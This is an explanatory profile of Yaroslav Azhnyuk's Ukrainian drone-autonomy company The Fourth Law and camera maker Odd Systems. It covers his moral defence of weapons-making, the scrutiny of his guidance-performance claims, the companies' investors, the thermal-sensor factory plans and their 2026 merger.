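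Azhnyuk says he knew nothing about weapons and first had to ask himself whether he was ready to make things that other people would use to kill. He thought about the atrocities in Bucha, the abducted children, and what he regards as Russia's intention to destroy Ukrainians as a nation. He concluded that fighting back was the only moral choice. He described his company's part as "just passing the ammunition" to the soldiers who fight.

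The interviewer accepted that making weapons to defend one's own country was morally defensible, but objected that Azhnyuk would probably sell the technology outside Ukraine, which would raise harder moral questions.

Azhnyuk replied that this is true of any technology. A knife can save a life in surgery or take one, and people in Russia and North Korea can use large language models. He accepted that makers bear some responsibility for how others use their tools, but thought that only a world with a single government could wait to work out every consequence before building anything. He said that someone who meets a wolf in a forest deals with the wolf first and consults Greenpeace afterwards.

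Azhnyuk has a point about urgency. Russia is also deploying AI-enabled drones, as NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports, so Ukrainian restraint would not have kept the technology out of use. But his wolf analogy justifies arming Ukraine, which the interviewer had already granted. It does not help decide which foreign buyers should get the technology, or what a maker should do if a buyer passes it on. Azhnyuk also did not say when the danger would have receded enough to address those questions. They were already practical in 2024, when he told AIN that The Fourth Law had begun a pilot project with an American drone manufacturer.

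The comparison with a knife is also weak because a knife can't choose whom it cuts. Azhnyuk told NPR that "it's the human that decides" how to use a tool. That is true of a drone whose pilot picks the target and leaves only the last few hundred metres to the computer. But in the same interview, he described software that could let a drone choose its own target.

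## The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, 2023 to December 2026

Azhnyuk started both of his defence companies in Kyiv near the end of 2023. The Fourth Law was his own project, aimed at building a small, cheap drone that could fly a whole mission without a pilot. Biggs (2026) reports in *Ukrainian autonomy company The Fourth Law unveils an anti-Shahed drone* that a group of engineers and military veterans helped him set it up. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that he started Odd Systems with his "Petcube co-founders, partners, and friends". He did not name them, but Andrii Taganskyi, who runs the camera business, also told Resilience Media that the company's co-founders had built Petcube.

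Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, dates The Fourth Law and Odd Systems to November 2023. Some sources date The Fourth Law to 2024, probably because outsiders first heard of the companies that year. Azhnyuk announced Odd Systems in February 2024, according to dev.ua's *There wouldn’t be enough fingers to list all our vacancies*.

Azhnyuk paid for both companies himself at first. In July 2024 he told AIN that he had been The Fourth Law's only investor until the previous month, and that he had financed Odd Systems from his savings. He gave no amounts. TechUkraine lists American and European funds and members of the Ukrainian diaspora among the early outside investors, and reports that The Fourth Law had no government contract at that point.

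In the AIN interview, Azhnyuk said he worked about 70 hours a week on The Fourth Law and at least four on Odd Systems, where hired managers were in charge most of the time. He was still guarded about the product. He talked about "sensitive cargo" and "last-mile delivery", and said too much information could do harm.

Odd Systems began as a drone maker, although its founders knew cameras from Petcube. Azhnyuk introduced it as a producer of "sports" FPV drones and parts, and its first known product was a drone called the Stus-7. Thermal cameras followed in October 2024. Later accounts leave out the drones. Azhnyuk told Latent Space that the company "was focused on making thermal cameras", and in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*, Stanislavova (2026) describes the Petcube team as switching from pet cameras to battlefield cameras.

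### Terminal guidance and the five levels

The Fourth Law's first product, the TFL-1, is an autonomy module for terminal guidance. It steers a drone over roughly the last 500 metres to a target the pilot has selected, even if the radio link fails. Links often fail at that point because of jamming or because the drone is flying too low.

NPR watched a drone test outside Kyiv in 2026. The pilot locked on to a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

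The company sells the module to other manufacturers, licenses the software, and fits the module to its own drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1. In July 2025 Azhnyuk said that thousands of modules were already at the front and that each added about $70 to the cost of a drone. He also said the TFL-1 could recognise a particular vehicle and follow its outline, while simpler systems follow a patch of pixels that the vehicle may leave. These details come from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. Another Kyiv Independent article was less favourable about this kind of guidance in general, describing the software as fairly simple machine vision and comparing it to the focus tracking on a good camera. A simple system may still be useful, and simplicity helps to keep the price down.

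Azhnyuk divides drone autonomy into five levels, an idea he took from self-driving cars. Level one is terminal guidance. At level two, the drone bombs a target that the pilot has selected. At level three, it finds a target and decides whether to attack it. At level four, it navigates by itself, without satellite positioning. At level five, it also takes off and lands by itself.

The level numbers follow the company's development plan, so the largest moral step comes at level three, where software takes over the choice of target from a person. Levels four and five automate only flying.

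By the end of 2025, The Fourth Law was mass-producing level one and had launched a level-two module, the TFL-2. In September 2025, Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers, began mass-producing drones with The Fourth Law's guidance on board. Azhnyuk predicted that most frontline drones would have similar systems within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest. In March 2026, Major Maksym Gromov, a Ukrainian officer who used the company's drones, said that guidance on even half of the drones Ukraine bought would transform the battlefield, so the share was probably still well under half.

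### The forecast of full autonomy

In July 2025 Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that "we're definitely going to see singular demos" of full autonomy by the end of the year. A single demonstration by any developer would have fulfilled this prediction, but the headline presented it as a forecast about his own company's drones.

There is no public record of The Fourth Law demonstrating a fully autonomous drone in 2025. The level-two module it launched that year still needs an operator to choose the target. In written answers to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, apparently from around the turn of the year, the company said that AI would not replace drone operators in the next two or three years. It thought drones might carry out some standard missions independently over the next five to ten years.

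Azhnyuk sounded much more confident on the Latent Space podcast in 2026, saying that full autonomy "is happening as we speak". He did not say whose drones he meant, or where or when they had flown, so the forecast remains unconfirmed. Military secrecy may explain the missing details, as he refused to answer another question in the interview for a similar reason.

Another developer may have done what Azhnyuk predicted before he made the prediction. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had tested drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Once switched to a "Terminator mode", the drones allegedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Nobody has confirmed the report, and Small Wars Journal does not connect the test with The Fourth Law. A secret test also may not fulfil Azhnyuk's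 prediction, which was about what "we're going to see".

Outside assessments have been more cautious than Azhnyuk's own. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, found significant progress in partial autonomy but called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached a similar conclusion from more than a dozen interviews.

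Azhnyuk has had to defend this technology publicly, most prominently in NPR's October 2026 report, which cited President Zelensky's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year. Azhnyuk replied that humans decide how to use any tool, and called his own systems "just sort of calculators". One of his testers added that humans select the target. But Azhnyuk told Latent Space that with full autonomy, a person decides only at the start, "the same way as you would fire an artillery". Unlike an artillery shell, which the crew aims at a chosen place, a level-three drone selects its own target in the area it searches. The commander is responsible for sending the drone, but nobody has looked at the particular person or vehicle and decided to attack. Azhnyuk also expects that in five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because weapons without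 it will cause more unintended harm. He may be right, but that depends on how often the software picks the wrong target, and he gave no error rates.

### How well the guidance works

The company's main performance claim is that several times as many missions succeed with terminal guidance, at a small extra cost. Its published figures have changed slightly over time.

| Date | Successful missions | Added cost per drone | Military units using the systems |
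|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 to 5 times as many | 10 to 20 per cent | "Numerous" |
| February 2026 | 2 to 4 times as many | 10 per cent | More than 50 |
| December 2026 | 2 to 4 times as many | About 10 per cent | More than 70 |

Tech.eu reported the first version as fact. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon to Scale Drone AI* attributed the second to a company press release, and Stanislavova attributed the December figures to the company. None of them describes how the company measured success, how many missions it counted or what it compared them with.

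Azhnyuk told Latent Space that an FPV drone costs $400 to $500, so a $70 module would add 14 to 18 per cent to its price. That fits the July 2025 claim, but the later figure of 10 per cent would be right only if the module were cheaper or the drone more expensive.

The most detailed evidence on performance comes from one unit. Azhnyuk said on Latent Space that a soldier with the call sign Grom, from a brigade using the company's drones, had raised his success rate from 20 to 71 per cent with terminal guidance alone. Grom is almost certainly Major Gromov, who gave the same 71 per cent figure at an event in March 2026. Smith (2026) reports the numbers behind that figure in *Ukraine’s autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale*. The unit launched 608 Lupynis drones in five months, and 436 hit their targets. Of those hits, 284 were on moving vehicles and personnel.

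With 608 launches, luck could explain a difference of only about four percentage points either way. The 20 per cent figure is weaker, because neither Azhnyuk nor Smith gives the number of launches behind it, the period or the type of drone. If the pilots had gained experience in the meantime, or had better cameras or easier targets, the module would explain only part of the improvement. A fair comparison would have the same pilots fly drones with and without the module during the same weeks.

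Gromov was speaking at a closed event that The Fourth Law and Odd Systems had organised for more than 200 guests from the army, government, industry and investment firms, and the companies had an interest in inviting a satisfied customer. A hit is also not always a success. Azhnyuk himself pointed out that some drones reach the target but fail to explode, and that others only damage it.

Other users have provided less evidence. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, commander of the 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade, said in July 2025 that his pilots had used the TFL-1 since March and that it had proved effective. He gave no numbers, and his statement appeared in coverage of the company's fundraising. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a hit rate of around 80 per cent for the Lupynis but does not say who measured it.

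No independent test has established how much terminal guidance helps, and the claimed two- to fourfold improvement is still the company's own figure. A large benefit is plausible because pilots often lose the picture just before impact, and the module addresses that problem.

Azhnyuk's claims for full autonomy are much larger. He told NPR that AI could make a force "10,000 times more effective". He seems to have reached that number by multiplying three estimates he gave on Latent Space: 100 times as many people able to use drones, ten times the mission success rate, and ten times as much use from each drone. A tenfold rise in the success rate is impossible for Gromov's unit, because a rate of 20 per cent can rise fivefold at most, and a rate of 71 per cent by far less.

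By the company's count, the number of military units using the guidance systems grew by about 40 per cent between February and December 2026. This figure does not measure how heavily each unit relies on them. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that the two companies' cameras and autonomy modules, counted together, are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones. Odd Systems alone had made hundreds of thousands of cameras by then, so most of those drones could be flying without The Fourth Law's guidance.

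### Cameras and investors

Thermal cameras show heat, so drones that carry them can fly at night. Odd Systems launched its first thermal camera, the Kurbas-256, on 24 October 2024 at prices from $250, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian tech firm launches affordable thermal cameras for military drones* (2024). Ukrainian interceptor drones now use Kurbas cameras to find Russia's long-range Shahed drones in the dark. In April 2026, Odd Systems launched the Svitlych, a daytime camera for low light.

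By then, cameras and video systems brought in more than 80 per cent of Odd Systems' revenue. The company used its own drones mainly to test new equipment, according to dev.ua's *80% of revenue is not drones*. Azhnyuk says that Odd Systems makes more thermal cameras than any other company outside China, but no independent ranking supports this.

He had stopped running Odd Systems by that time. In January 2025 he was advertising 15 jobs at the two companies, including one for a chief executive of "a manufacturing business". Roman Medvediev became chief executive of Odd Systems in October 2025, after working at the industrial group SCM and the software companies Creatio and EOS Data Analytics. He was to organise the company for growth and foreign sales, while Azhnyuk still took part in the main decisions. The companies did not announce the change at the time. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company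 Odd Systems unveils low-light camera for drones and ground robots* (2026) quotes Medvediev as chief executive, but six months later NPR still described Azhnyuk as running both companies.

In July 2025 The Fourth Law announced investment from venture funds and angel investors in the EU, the US and Canada, but did not name the investors or disclose the amount. Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones has attracted funding* calls this the company's first funding round. It was the first the company had announced, but Azhnyuk had told AIN about outside money a year earlier.

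Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, invested in The Fourth Law in February 2026. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had met Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, and Brave1 afterwards introduced the two companies' teams. The Fourth Law said it would use the money to develop defences against Shahed-type drones, and in March it unveiled an interceptor called Zerov.

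Axon is the only investor in The Fourth Law that these reports name. As a large public company, it probably looked closely at the business before buying a stake, but it is hard to judge what The Fourth Law was worth without knowing the price. *Axon makes a strategic investment in The Fourth Law* (Lunden, 2026) reports that the company would not give its valuation or the total it had raised. Lunden thought the amount might appear in one of Axon's stock-market filings. In December the companies had still not disclosed their total funding.

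### Project Foundation

Odd Systems' cameras depend on heat-detecting sensors that the company does not make. These sensors are specialised semiconductors, and most of the affordable ones come from China. In Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Company Odd Systems to Build Thermal Imaging Sensor Factory*, a co-founder of Odd Systems says that Europe makes fewer than 500,000 sensors a year, and that Ukraine uses that many in about five months. The co-founder adds that European sensors cost five times as much as Chinese ones and are almost impossible to buy, because European customers need them too.

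The company first proposed making its own sensors at one factory, in Ukraine or abroad, that would triple Europe's output. In March 2026 it announced "Odd Camera Factory One", which it called Ukraine's first factory for mass-producing camera sensors. On 9 October the two companies launched Project Foundation, a plan for production in both Europe and the US, with headquarters in Eindhoven in the Netherlands. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems launch target Project Foundation* (2026) lists drones, robotics, cars and industry among the intended markets. The European division is called First Foundation and the American one Second Foundation, after Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels. The Fourth Law's name also comes from Asimov, after his laws of robotics.

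The project is supposed to quadruple Europe's production of thermal sensors and double that of the US within three years. If Europe now makes just under 500,000 a year, quadrupling would bring it to nearly two million. Odd Systems says Ukraine needs more than two million, so even if the project fully succeeded, Europe would make too few sensors to meet Ukraine's need alone.

The first products are due in 2027. Iryna Suprunyuk, The Fourth Law's communications director, told Militarnyi in December 2026 that dependence on Chinese components was critical. Neither company has made thermal sensors on close to this scale. Semiconductors are harder to manufacture than pet cameras, and Petcube's founders learned in 2014 how much can go wrong when a working design goes into production.

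The companies also signed a memorandum of understanding in October with Performance Drone Works, an American defence company, to explore making Kurbas cameras and thermal sensors in the US. The published accounts mention no order or investment. Other foreign projects include an interceptor with the Danish company Terma and drone production in Lithuania with RSI Europe.

### The merger

Azhnyuk announced the merger of The Fourth Law and Odd Systems on 1 December 2026, at a European defence summit held by the publication Tectonic. Earlier that year, he had said on Latent Space that the companies were growing closer and would probably merge. They already sold their products together, and many drones carried products from both companies.

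The companies said they merged mainly to grow, because customers wanted more cameras and guidance systems than they could make. As one company, they expect to raise production, spend more on research, get better terms from suppliers and pay for larger projects such as the sensor factories. The merger does not itself add production capacity, but it may make fundraising easier, since investors can now buy into both the autonomy software and the cameras, which already sell in large numbers.

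Customers should notice little change at first. The Odd Systems brand is disappearing, but the cameras keep their names, and buyers will deal with the same teams. Medvediev runs the merged company's camera business under Azhnyuk, the chief executive.

The merger probably changed more for the owners. Azhnyuk had founded Odd Systems with partners, while Axon and the other funds had bought shares in The Fourth Law. The merger required deciding what each company was worth, which determined how much of the new company each group would own. The companies have not published those terms or Azhnyuk's stake.
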